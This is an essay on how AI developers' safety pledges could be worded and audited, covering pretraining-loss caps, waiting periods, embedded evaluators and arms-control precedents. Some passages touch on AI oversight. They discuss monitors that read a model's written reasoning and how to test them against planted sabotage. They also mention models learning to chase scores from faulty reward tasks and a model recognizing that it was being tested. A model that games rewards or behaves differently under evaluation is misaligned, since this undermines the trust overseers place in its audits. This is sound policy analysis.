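Kaplow's comparison also assumes that somebody will eventually decide what the standard means. No court will ever apply the phrase "corner-cutting on safety standards" to a particular launch, although it sounds like a legal standard. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators confirm whether companies took adequate time, but as he describes their role, they would need further power to make a company wait, beyond verifying and reporting.

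*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers another way to compare commitments. It rates international agreements on obligation (how firmly the parties are bound), precision (how clearly the agreement defines the required conduct), and delegation (how much authority a third party has to interpret and enforce it). An agreement can rate high on one and low on the others. OpenAI's Charter, for example, uses the language of firm obligation but gives no outsider a role. The Accord brings in outside auditors, but they report to a committee of the company's own board.

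An outside judge with the power to interpret a pledge can partly make up for vague wording, and precise wording reduces the need for such a judge. Doctors' duty to give patients reasonable care is vague, but courts have decided many cases about what it requires. A promise to test for 20 working days needs much less interpretation, because anyone who knows the dates can check whether it was kept. When a pledge is vague and has no outside judge, the developer decides for itself whether it has complied.

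### When vague wording is justified

Vague wording can make an agreement possible. Amodei and Zuckerberg disagreed about a coordinated slowdown, yet both signed the Accord. If it had limited the pace of AI development, Zuckerberg would probably not have signed, and Meta would not have promised to admit an outside auditor.

Precise limits can also fail when the technology changes in ways nobody foresaw. A limit written in early 2024 might well have been based on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, so a developer could have obeyed the limit and still raced ahead. A vaguer promise to limit dangerous capabilities would at least have covered models such as OpenAI's o3.

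Companies also have a legal reason to keep joint pledges about pace vague. A joint pledge that answered all six questions might have given the September plaintiffs the evidence of a binding commitment that their case lacks. A developer that wants everyone to slow down may therefore leave out details on its lawyers' advice. This reason does not excuse vagueness when a company promises on its own to test its models for longer.

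Uncertainty justifies vague wording only about things the signatories couldn't have known. Nobody in September 2026 could have listed every safeguard that a model trained in 2028 would need, so the Accord's phrase "robust internal controls" is defensible. But it takes no foresight to set a start date, name an auditor or decide whether to publish the results. If a pledge leaves these out, the more likely explanation is that the signatories couldn't agree on them or didn't want them.

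Vague wording is also easier to defend as a first step. The Accord commits the companies to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and leaves open whether its measures will become law. Amodei called it only "a start" and told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it more as an accomplishment, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

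Observers can test these two views by checking whether the meetings produce a written standard with dates and a named auditor, and how each company responds to proposals for more precise wording. A company that resists every such proposal while citing the Accord as proof of its restraint can no longer defend the vagueness as a first step.

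## Writing limits whose breach can be shown

In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on AI labs to slow down voluntarily until the industry had safety standards. He wanted such slowdowns to become "commonplace", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). A lab could agree with that call without changing what it did. Eleven weeks later he proposed that developers agree on a numerical limit for their models, to hold until people can monitor AI better. Others could show that a developer had broken that limit, provided that everyone knew the number, how to measure it and who would measure it.

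### A common limit on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He accepts that publishing OpenAI's figures would help its competitors. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 by November, and an unreleased model 0.732.

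Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" to appear when loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them. The unreleased model's loss was 0.029 below Astra's, so another drop of that size would bring OpenAI's loss to 0.703, just above that range.

He wants developers to commit to limits based on loss "and other measurements", and to cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. After reaching the milestone, developers would set the next limit.

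The milestone needs to be defined as carefully as the number, or a developer could announce that its latest monitor was the successor whenever it wanted to go ahead. A testable version might require the monitor to catch 95 of 100 acts of sabotage that an outside team planted, while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of harmless work. Someone also has to decide whether the monitor passed, and Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki doesn't say who.

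A common limit also has to work for models that divide text differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose developer A's model splits a passage into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, for a total of about 99, and developer B's splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.50, for a total of 100. B's model is slightly worse at predicting the passage, but a limit that stops training when loss falls below 0.70 per token would stop B and not A.

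Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, as long as both models read the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make a shared test set fairly easily.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in reply on 4 December. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and stayed there for two more versions of Sonnet. According to 机器之心, they fell in 2026 from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's.

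Kaplan and Pachocki agree on much of the case for using loss to set a limit. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, and it keeps falling after models have reached the top scores on ordinary tests. Researchers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts, so a limit could stop a model before later training makes it more capable. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

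One problem with a limit on loss is that loss does not reflect capability gains from reinforcement learning. A limit that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but allowed the more capable o3, at 0.902. Similarly, the three versions of Anthropic's Sonnet with a loss of 0.279 scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's capability index.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among reasoning models with published weights, scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve their rate of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because a company that couldn't improve its pretraining would probably put more effort into reinforcement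 learning.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change the last phase of pretraining, for example, or train a model partly on something other than predicting the next token. The model might be just as capable, and customers don't choose models by their loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have an infinite loss on ordinary text, because it gives some of the correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they would need to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. They might also disagree about what counts as cheating when a company has a good technical reason for changing its method.

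According to Kaplan, a capability index is harder to game in this way, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores. That is true of released models, but an unreleased model has no customers, so its developer could give it little time to think during testing and report the low score. Outsiders could rely on an unreleased model's scores only if they ran the tests themselves.

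His remaining worry is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to pursue a high score. The company has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

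Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. In an automated audit, misalignment scores fell with size, from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which may partly explain its better score. Kaplan concedes that stronger pretraining can also make models harder to monitor, since OpenAI found that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. He expects monitors to improve along with the models. Four models from one company can't settle whether stronger pretraining makes models safer, and the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning.

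Larsen and colleagues raise another problem with most ways of slowing down. While a cap is in force, researchers keep finding better methods that they aren't allowed to use in full. If the cap ends, or one company breaks it, progress could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the cap. Larsen and colleagues still favor a cap on loss as one part of a larger scheme, partly because developers could correct a flawed standard once it was in place.

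Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. He would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far humans remain involved. These four measures cover far more than loss does, but to turn them into a limit, developers would have to agree beforehand what happens when a model is acceptable on three and alarming on the fourth.

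### Amodei's waiting period

Four days before Kaplan's article, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a limit based on time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. For pacing, he favors blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

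The waiting period is much easier to test than Amodei's September call to slow down, because an auditor could check it against a calendar and a record of who used the model. Its weak point is the phrase "significantly greater". If that means 5 points on a capability index, a developer whose models improve by 4 points every month would gain 48 points in a year without ever having to wait, as long as each model is compared with the one before. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period would prevent this.

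Amodei also announced some voluntary steps. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day waiting period, and will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks while it works on alignment and on protecting its models from theft. Outsiders will find the delay hard to check, because only someone who saw the earlier plan could tell whether the start date had moved. A start on 12 February would be a six-week delay if Anthropic had planned to start on 1 January, but no delay if it had always planned to start in mid-February.

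In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models how fast AI might develop, estimated what these steps would achieve. The table gives his median estimates, which are highly uncertain. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that a developer applies the waiting periods the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
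|---|---|---|
| **60 to 90-day waiting period** | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| **14-day waiting period** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, his model suggests that the six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the company can then start the run with better methods. On these estimates, the six weeks would do much less than the 14 days, even though they sound like a larger sacrifice.

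Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. He would also rather cap the computing power used for AI research than decide whether each new model is safe enough.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the proposals. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards most effectively when it leads, but admits that its lead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that this strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence too, and that even Anthropic's standards are "still woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes.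 Otherwise, a company could avoid liability by complying with a weak limit.

### What a limit could measure

Most existing laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. Engineers often estimate pretraining compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 500 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just under 10²⁶, the threshold at which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat a model as a frontier model.

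Most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fell below that threshold, and Anthropic wants to lower it to 10²⁵. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ in a single training run, even if it put no limit on its research. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. Forum member Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought loss was "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

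A limit on how much AI speeds up a company's own research would most directly address what Amodei fears, but the speedup is hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll, the median researcher estimated a fourfold gain in output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used the code figures to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. If Anthropic had promised to keep the gain below threefold, the poll would suggest it had broken that promise, but Kwa's estimate would not settle whether it had. A cap on the computing power that AI agents may use for research would avoid this dispute, though a company could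 still argue about which work counts as research.

| What is limited | How to measure it | How a developer could evade it | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Count the operations in every stage of training | Use more efficient methods or train on another model's outputs | Rough estimates from outside, exact figures only from company records |
| **Pretraining loss** | Test on a shared text and divide by its length | Make loss look worse, or shift effort to reinforcement learning | Nothing without access to the model before its later training |
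| **Capability index** | Run a fixed set of tests at the model's strongest settings | Keep the best model private, or test it at weak settings | Scores of released models |
| **Internal use of AI for research** | Record the computing power that AI agents use for research | Label research as safety or product work | Nothing without company records |
| **Time between testing and release or internal use** | Compare dates | Call a new model an update, or use an early version before the clock starts | Public release dates, but not test dates or internal use |

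### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Much of what these limits cover happens inside the company, so the developer has to let outsiders in. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with the embedded evaluators he promised in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give several outside organizations access to internal systems, processes and data comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. These organizations would also monitor measures such as how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI has also brought in evaluators, whom Mowshowitz (2026) described in *AI #195* as "somewhat embedded".

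Evaluators with that access could test a model the public has never heard of and check for hidden training runs. A company with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the jobs on its list add up to 170 million, the evaluators should ask what happened to the other 46 million. Idle or broken chips will explain some of the gap, but 46 million chip-hours is enough for a large training run.

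Finding a breach is little use to the public if evaluators can't report it. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of METR's best evidence. A precise limit reduces this problem because evaluators can publish whether the company kept it without revealing the model's loss and scores or the company's methods. If the limit is only to "pace capabilities", evaluators who report a breach have to explain what the phrase means and show their evidence, much of which the company may want to keep secret. The contract should therefore state from the start that the company may remove trade secrets from a report but may not change or delay the verdict. It should also protect evaluators from losing access for reporting a breach.

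### Rewriting "we will pace capabilities"

A developer that wants to promise this in a testable way could put it in the following form:

> From 1 January to 31 December 2027, the best score reached by any of our models, released or unreleased, will not rise by more than 5 points in any 90 days. Scores will come from a named index, with the same tests all year and each model run at its strongest settings. A model counts from the day anyone uses it for work other than testing it. A named outside evaluator will run the tests and publish, within two weeks of the end of each quarter, whether we kept to this limit. There are no exceptions. If a model exceeds the limit, we will stop using it until its score is within the limit.

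Suppose a developer's best released model scores 170 at the start of a quarter and its best internal model scores 172. Ninety days later, the developer has replaced the released model with one that scores 174, and its best internal model scores 181. The best released score has risen by 4 points and the best internal score by 9.

The developer has broken the clause above, which covers unreleased models. If the clause had covered only released models, the developer would have been one point within the limit. If it had said only "our models", both sides could have claimed to be right. A critic might measure from the best model the public had at the start to the best model the company had at the end, and find a gain of 11. Evidence about the models could not settle which reading is right, because the disagreement is about what the promise means.

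Something very close to this happened at Anthropic between August and November 2026, though the company had promised no such limit. On its own index, its best released model gained 4.8 points (from 174.6 to 179.4), while its best unreleased model gained 10.5 (from 175.8 to 186.3).

A limit on released models has the advantage that anyone can test them. But a developer could obey it for a year at the rates in the example and finish with a released model at 186 and an internal one at 208. The gap would have grown from 2 points to 22, and the developer could use the stronger model in its research. The internal model matters more to anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, and a limit that leaves it out mainly controls what customers get.

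The clause limits gains over any 90 days because a limit per calendar quarter would let a developer gain 5 points on 31 March and another 5 on 1 April. It names the index because results can depend on the version used. GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's version, according to Mowshowitz, but scored 3 points lower on Anthropic's. The clause also fixes the tests because adding harder ones partway through the year could change every score.

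Even then, a small excess might be measurement error. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% confidence interval from 140.9 to 143.7. If two scores each have a margin of about 1.4 points and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a margin of about 2. A measured gain of 9 points is then clearly over the limit, but a measured gain of 6 might be a true gain of 4. The developer and the evaluator could agree that the measured score is final, or that only a gain above 7 counts as a breach. Either rule works if they choose it before they see the results.

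A precisely worded limit can still be loose. Five points every 90 days comes to about 20 a year. Anthropic would have to slow down to meet that limit, since METR's estimate implies a rate of 29 points a year. But the record on Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived, and a developer that had been improving at that rate could sign the clause and then speed up by 40% without breaking it.

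## How arms control assigns blame for a broken agreement

A precise limit makes a breach easier to prove, but someone still has to compare the facts with the text, hear the accused party's answer, and decide how much the breach matters and how to respond. Governments have done this with arms treaties for about a century. Even correct accusations could take years to settle.

### From a suspicious fact to a finding of fault

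In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help run a nationwide defense. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 700 kilometers from the border and faced northeast across Siberia.

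But the treaty allowed large radars anywhere if they were for tracking objects in space, and the Soviet government said that this one was. The dispute was therefore about the radar's purpose. Satellites could not photograph that, so American officials inferred it from the radar's position, direction and capability. In a January 1984 report to Congress, Ronald Reagan said that the radar "almost certainly" broke the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). By the end of 1985 his administration had dropped "almost certainly". Reagan wrote in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* (1987) that continued construction and the lack of a credible alternative explanation had strengthened the case.

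The Soviets answered with their own accusations. In an internal memo from November 1987, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) complained that the United States had put a similar radar in Greenland and was building another in Britain, both outside its territory. The Americans replied that they were only modernizing old radars. The memo proposed that both sides mothball the disputed radars and drop their claims. As a last resort, the Soviets would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. Either deal would have ended the dispute without deciding who had broken the treaty.

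The United States also had to decide how much the radar mattered. In August 1988 it called the radar a significant violation of a central element of the treaty, in a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that it considered declaring a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to leave. Instead it stayed in the treaty and refused to conclude new nuclear agreements until the radar was gone.

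Mikhail Gorbachev promised in September 1989 to take the radar down without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who had helped write the 1987 memo, called the radar "an open violation". He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Demolition was under way by May 1990.

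Pride probably delayed the settlement. In *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, an ambassador said the Americans were as determined to extract an admission as the Soviets were to avoid one. The accuser also benefited from the dispute. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted that the radar had strengthened Reagan's case for his own missile-defense program. That benefit gave other countries a reason to want evidence they could check, though it didn't make the accusation false.

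### Grades of certainty

Reagan's 1984 report examined seven accusations. For each, it set out the agreement's legal status, the obligation, the question and the finding. The status mattered because some commitments were legally binding and others only political. A similar report on an AI company would need to separate what the law requires from what the company has promised.

The findings also differed in certainty. The table lists grades from the 1987 directive, with invented examples of how an evaluator might apply them to a company that promised to test every model for 20 working days.

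| Finding | Soviet activity | Comparable finding about an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| **Violation** | The Krasnoyarsk radar | Its own records show ten days of testing |
| **Probable or likely violation** | Nuclear tests that seemed to exceed the agreed size | Testers remember about twelve days, and the company withholds its records |
| **Potential violation** | Missile-defense parts that seemed designed to be movable | It has planned a launch that leaves time for only twelve days |
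| **Ambiguous** | Launchers that might reload too quickly | It tested for 20 days, but eight were on an early version |
| **Insufficient evidence** | Air-defense missiles that might also stop ballistic missiles | No outsider knows when testing began |

Reagan's officials did not apply the grades very consistently. They wrote that they had too little evidence to fully assess one set of radar tests, but also that the Soviets had "probably" broken the treaty. The grades also mix doubts about facts with doubts about wording. More evidence could settle how long a company tested its model, but not whether days spent on an early version count toward what it promised. An evaluator should therefore state separately how certain the facts are and how clearly the promise covers them.

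Even a finding of violation, the top grade, can be wrong. The 1984 report combined two charges in one such finding, that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program and that it was involved in the use of toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Russia later admitted the program. But *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) reports that the toxin charge, known as "Yellow Rain", failed to convince many American allies, who concluded that the United States could not be trusted with evidence. Separate findings would have let readers accept one charge and doubt the other.

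The two countries' treaty banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Because nobody could predict an explosion's size exactly, they agreed in advance that one or two slight, unintended excesses a year would not count as violations. A limit on capability scores could include a similar allowance for measurement error.

### Breaches without bad faith

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. They say violations more often result from unclear wording, inability to comply, or the time that large changes take, and they compare these causes to defenses in court.

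Chayes and Chayes give an American example of unclear treaty wording. The ABM Treaty banned tests of certain missile-defense "components". When the Reagan administration wanted to test space-based defenses, a legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against detailed internal rules and concluded that the items were too weak to count as components. The lawyers applied the rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret, and outsiders could not necessarily see the features that made a test legal. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted the same argument from the Soviets. If an AI company uses private criteria to decide which models are "new", outsiders likewise have to trust its judgment.

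When countries failed to report fully under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, it was mainly because they couldn't. Four years after the treaty was signed, only about half the members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it covered, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. An AI company might likewise miss a deadline for outside testing because no qualified tester is available. That defense is fair the first time, but much weaker if the company makes the same promise the next year without finding a tester.

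Chayes and Chayes also think that a treaty can work without perfect compliance. American police tolerate drivers who go a little over the speed limit. Similarly, the United States lived with many alleged Soviet violations because none threatened the central bargain that neither side would build a nationwide missile defense. Parties to an AI agreement might tolerate a safety report that is a week late, but they would not tolerate secret training of a forbidden model, because nobody would have signed if they had expected it.

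### The case for penalties

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that high compliance may only mean that governments sign easy treaties. They compare this to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that stops rehearsing can still make few mistakes if it switches to simpler music.

The depth of a treaty can be measured by how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done anyway. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement of 1979, was shallow by this measure because it still allowed a 50–70% increase in nuclear weapons. In one model of a trade treaty, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish cheating by suspending the deal. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Even the threat of ending the deal forever can sustain a cut of only about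 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate why compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence of how countries would treat deep ones. Similarly, if AI companies all keep a limit that barely slows them, that doesn't show they would keep a demanding one without penalties.

The American strategist Fred Iklé raised the problem of penalties in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?". His study from the year before, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), considered four possible consequences of getting caught: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps to restore the earlier balance, and steps that go further. He thought restoring the balance was a poor deterrent because a cheat who is caught ends up no worse off than before.

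Suppose a breach is worth 10 points to the violator if nobody notices, and the chance of detection is 90%. If detection only cancels the gain, the breach is still worth 1 point on average. An additional penalty of 2 points for being caught lowers that average to −0.8. But if the injured party imposes the penalty only half the time, the average rises to 0.1, so the violator again gains from the breach. An AI company that releases a model too early and only has to finish the tests afterward is in an even better position, since it may keep the customers it won in the meantime.

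The history of oil tankers partly supports both sides of this debate. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges were 3 to 30 times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, so that they would no longer fill dirty oil tanks with seawater and empty them at sea. Compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could see the tanks, which supports the case for better-designed rules. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. For AI companies, a rule that cloud providers may not host a model without an auditor's certificate would similarly combine a requirement that is easy to check with a penalty for not meeting it.

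### Three other treaties

At Krasnoyarsk, the governments agreed on the radar's location but disagreed about its purpose. Other treaties have failed because of their wording, because they left something out, or because one side could hide the facts.

The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". It did not define war or self-defense, and it named nobody to judge a breach. When Japanese troops seized Manchuria in 1931, Japan called the operation self-defense and did not declare war. A League of Nations commission rejected that claim a year later. By then Japan controlled the territory. Outsiders could reach a verdict despite the pact's vague wording, but only after an investigation that the pact had not provided for, and too late to affect the outcome.

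The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was far more exact. It limited the total tonnage of battleships to 525,000 each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan. It capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in building cruisers of exactly that size. Because this race broke no rules, no finding of breach could have stopped it. A cap on pretraining could likewise shift competition to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan warned.

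Some navies also broke the limits. Downs and colleagues report that a Japanese cruiser, the *Atago*, and an Italian one were each 20% over their announced size. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons each, although the limit for such conversions was 33,000. It relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack, but that clause was meant for rebuilding existing ships. Downs and colleagues also count the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95% heavier than Japan had announced. But Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty, so the understated weight is evidence of deception, not of a breach. A powerful new AI model can likewise alarm rivals without breaking any agreement.

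The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and later displayed a missile that it said could fly only 480 kilometers. The treaty's wording was clear this time, but outsiders could not easily check the missile's range, and inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. Russia replied that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles, which the United States denied. A commission created by the treaty discussed the dispute without settling it.

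The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019 with the support of its NATO allies, who accepted its finding that Russia had violated the treaty. Later that month it tested a land-based cruise missile from a launcher related to those in Romania, and Russia presented the test as proof of its complaint that the Romanian launchers violated the treaty. The test did not show that the United States had broken the treaty while it was in force. Withdrawal removed the treaty's limits on both countries. Competitor clauses carry the same risk, since a developer that responds to a rival's breach by lowering its own safeguards harms the public as well as the rival.

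### When precautions look like threats

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explains how countries can alarm each other without meaning to. Many of the steps that make one country safer make others less safe, a problem he calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade. When Germany built a fleet of its own, Britain saw it as a threat. The dilemma's severity depends on whether attack is easier than defense, and on whether other countries can tell which one a country is preparing for.

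| | Attack is easier | Defense is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Most dangerous, since even a peaceful country has reason to arm for attack | Suspicion remains, but countries can be secure at the same time |
| **Preparations look different** | Peaceful countries can recognize each other, but aggression may pay | Safest |

Blame is hardest to assign in the top row, where the same weapons suit both attack and defense. If a country buys them, its neighbor may honestly mistake it for an aggressor and arm in response, and each can then point to the other's weapons as proof of aggression. In the bottom row, a country that buys weapons for attack reveals something about its plans.

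AI developers face a similar problem if outsiders can't tell safety research from capability research. Some safety work is like a fortress, which can protect territory but not invade it. Guarding a model's weights against theft, isolating test systems and reporting accidents do little to make the next model more capable. Other work improves both safety and capabilities. Researchers developed methods of training AI on people's judgments partly to make it do what people want, and companies then used those methods to turn language models into popular products. An AI system that could do safety research by itself could probably do capability research too.

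Diplomats between the world wars had the same trouble separating offensive weapons from defensive ones. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, answered that some cases were clear even though the line was blurred, and that negotiators could ask whether a weapon was more useful for attack or defense. An evaluator could ask a similar question about a research project, but would also have to track how the results are used. A method for detecting deception is safety work while a company uses it to monitor its models. If the company then uses it to train a stronger model, that label no longer describes the project's purpose.

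Suppose developer A buys 50,000 chips to monitor its models, and developer B learns of the purchase but not its purpose. B may assume that A is preparing a larger training run and speed up its own. If A lets an auditor confirm how it uses the chips, B has much less excuse for speeding up. Without such a check, B's fear may be reasonable even though it is mistaken.

A developer's fear is a better excuse when waiting would put it in danger. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. The sea protected Britain, so it could wait to see what others did, while Austria had strong neighbors and felt it had to react early. By the same reasoning, a company with plenty of money and a secure position has less excuse for assuming the worst than one that a single lost product cycle could ruin.

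Fear can also narrow the choices people consider. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It never considered the case where neither did. An AI company's planning documents could have the same gap. If they compare only winning, losing and racing, the company can hardly claim to have found restraint impossible.

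Even when safety work is recognizable, it may not reveal a developer's motives. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) points out that if defense has the advantage, every country has reason to adopt a defensive posture, whatever its intentions. Publishing safety research that also pleases customers is similarly weak evidence of restraint. Delaying a profitable model or signing a pledge that would delay launches is stronger evidence.

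### What AI developers could borrow

Graded findings would work well for AI, because evaluators will often have good but incomplete evidence. The same evaluator should grade every developer on the same scale. A company that judges only its rivals, or grades itself by private criteria, will convince few people.

The evaluator should also give the accused developer a right of reply before publication, with a deadline. The developer may know of an innocent explanation, and a poor answer is evidence, as it was at Krasnoyarsk. If the developer responds by accusing a rival, the evaluator should open a separate case. Otherwise, two companies that both broke their promises could agree to drop their complaints, and the public would learn of neither breach.

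The 1972 arms agreements also created a permanent commission where the two governments could discuss such disputes. AI developers could use a similar forum to settle whether a modified model counts as new before any launch depends on the answer. The forum could also address small stretches of the rules early. Before building the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviets had put others as far as 400 kilometers from the border, and the United States did not react. According to Chayes and Chayes, some observers thought this silence encouraged the Soviets to build the Krasnoyarsk radar 700 kilometers from the border. A government agency might be the best host for an AI forum, since rivals that meet privately to discuss their launches risk an antitrust case. The INF dispute shows that a forum can't settle much if one side withholds the facts and nobody can make it produce them.

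AI companies operate under national law, whereas no court can normally compel a great power to hand over its records or pay a fine. A regulator with the right powers could demand the companies' test logs, protect employees who report a breach and block a release, so an agreement between developers in one country need not rely on rivals punishing each other. An agreement that includes developers in both the United States and China would face most of the difficulties of arms control.

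Weapons are easier to count and destroy than AI models. The Krasnoyarsk radar was 30 stories high, took years to build and could not be copied. After its demolition, everyone could see that it was gone. A company can copy a model's weights in hours, and an evaluator who watches the company delete one copy can't be sure there isn't another. Satellite images can show large data centers, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or processing customers' requests.

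The United States also found the radar without Soviet permission. A developer can't lawfully spy on a competitor in the same way, and embedded evaluators depend on the company they evaluate for access. If the company withdraws that access just as they begin to ask about a possible breach, they should publish the withdrawal and its date. Even if they can't prove the breach, they can report that the evidence is insufficient because the company withdrew access.

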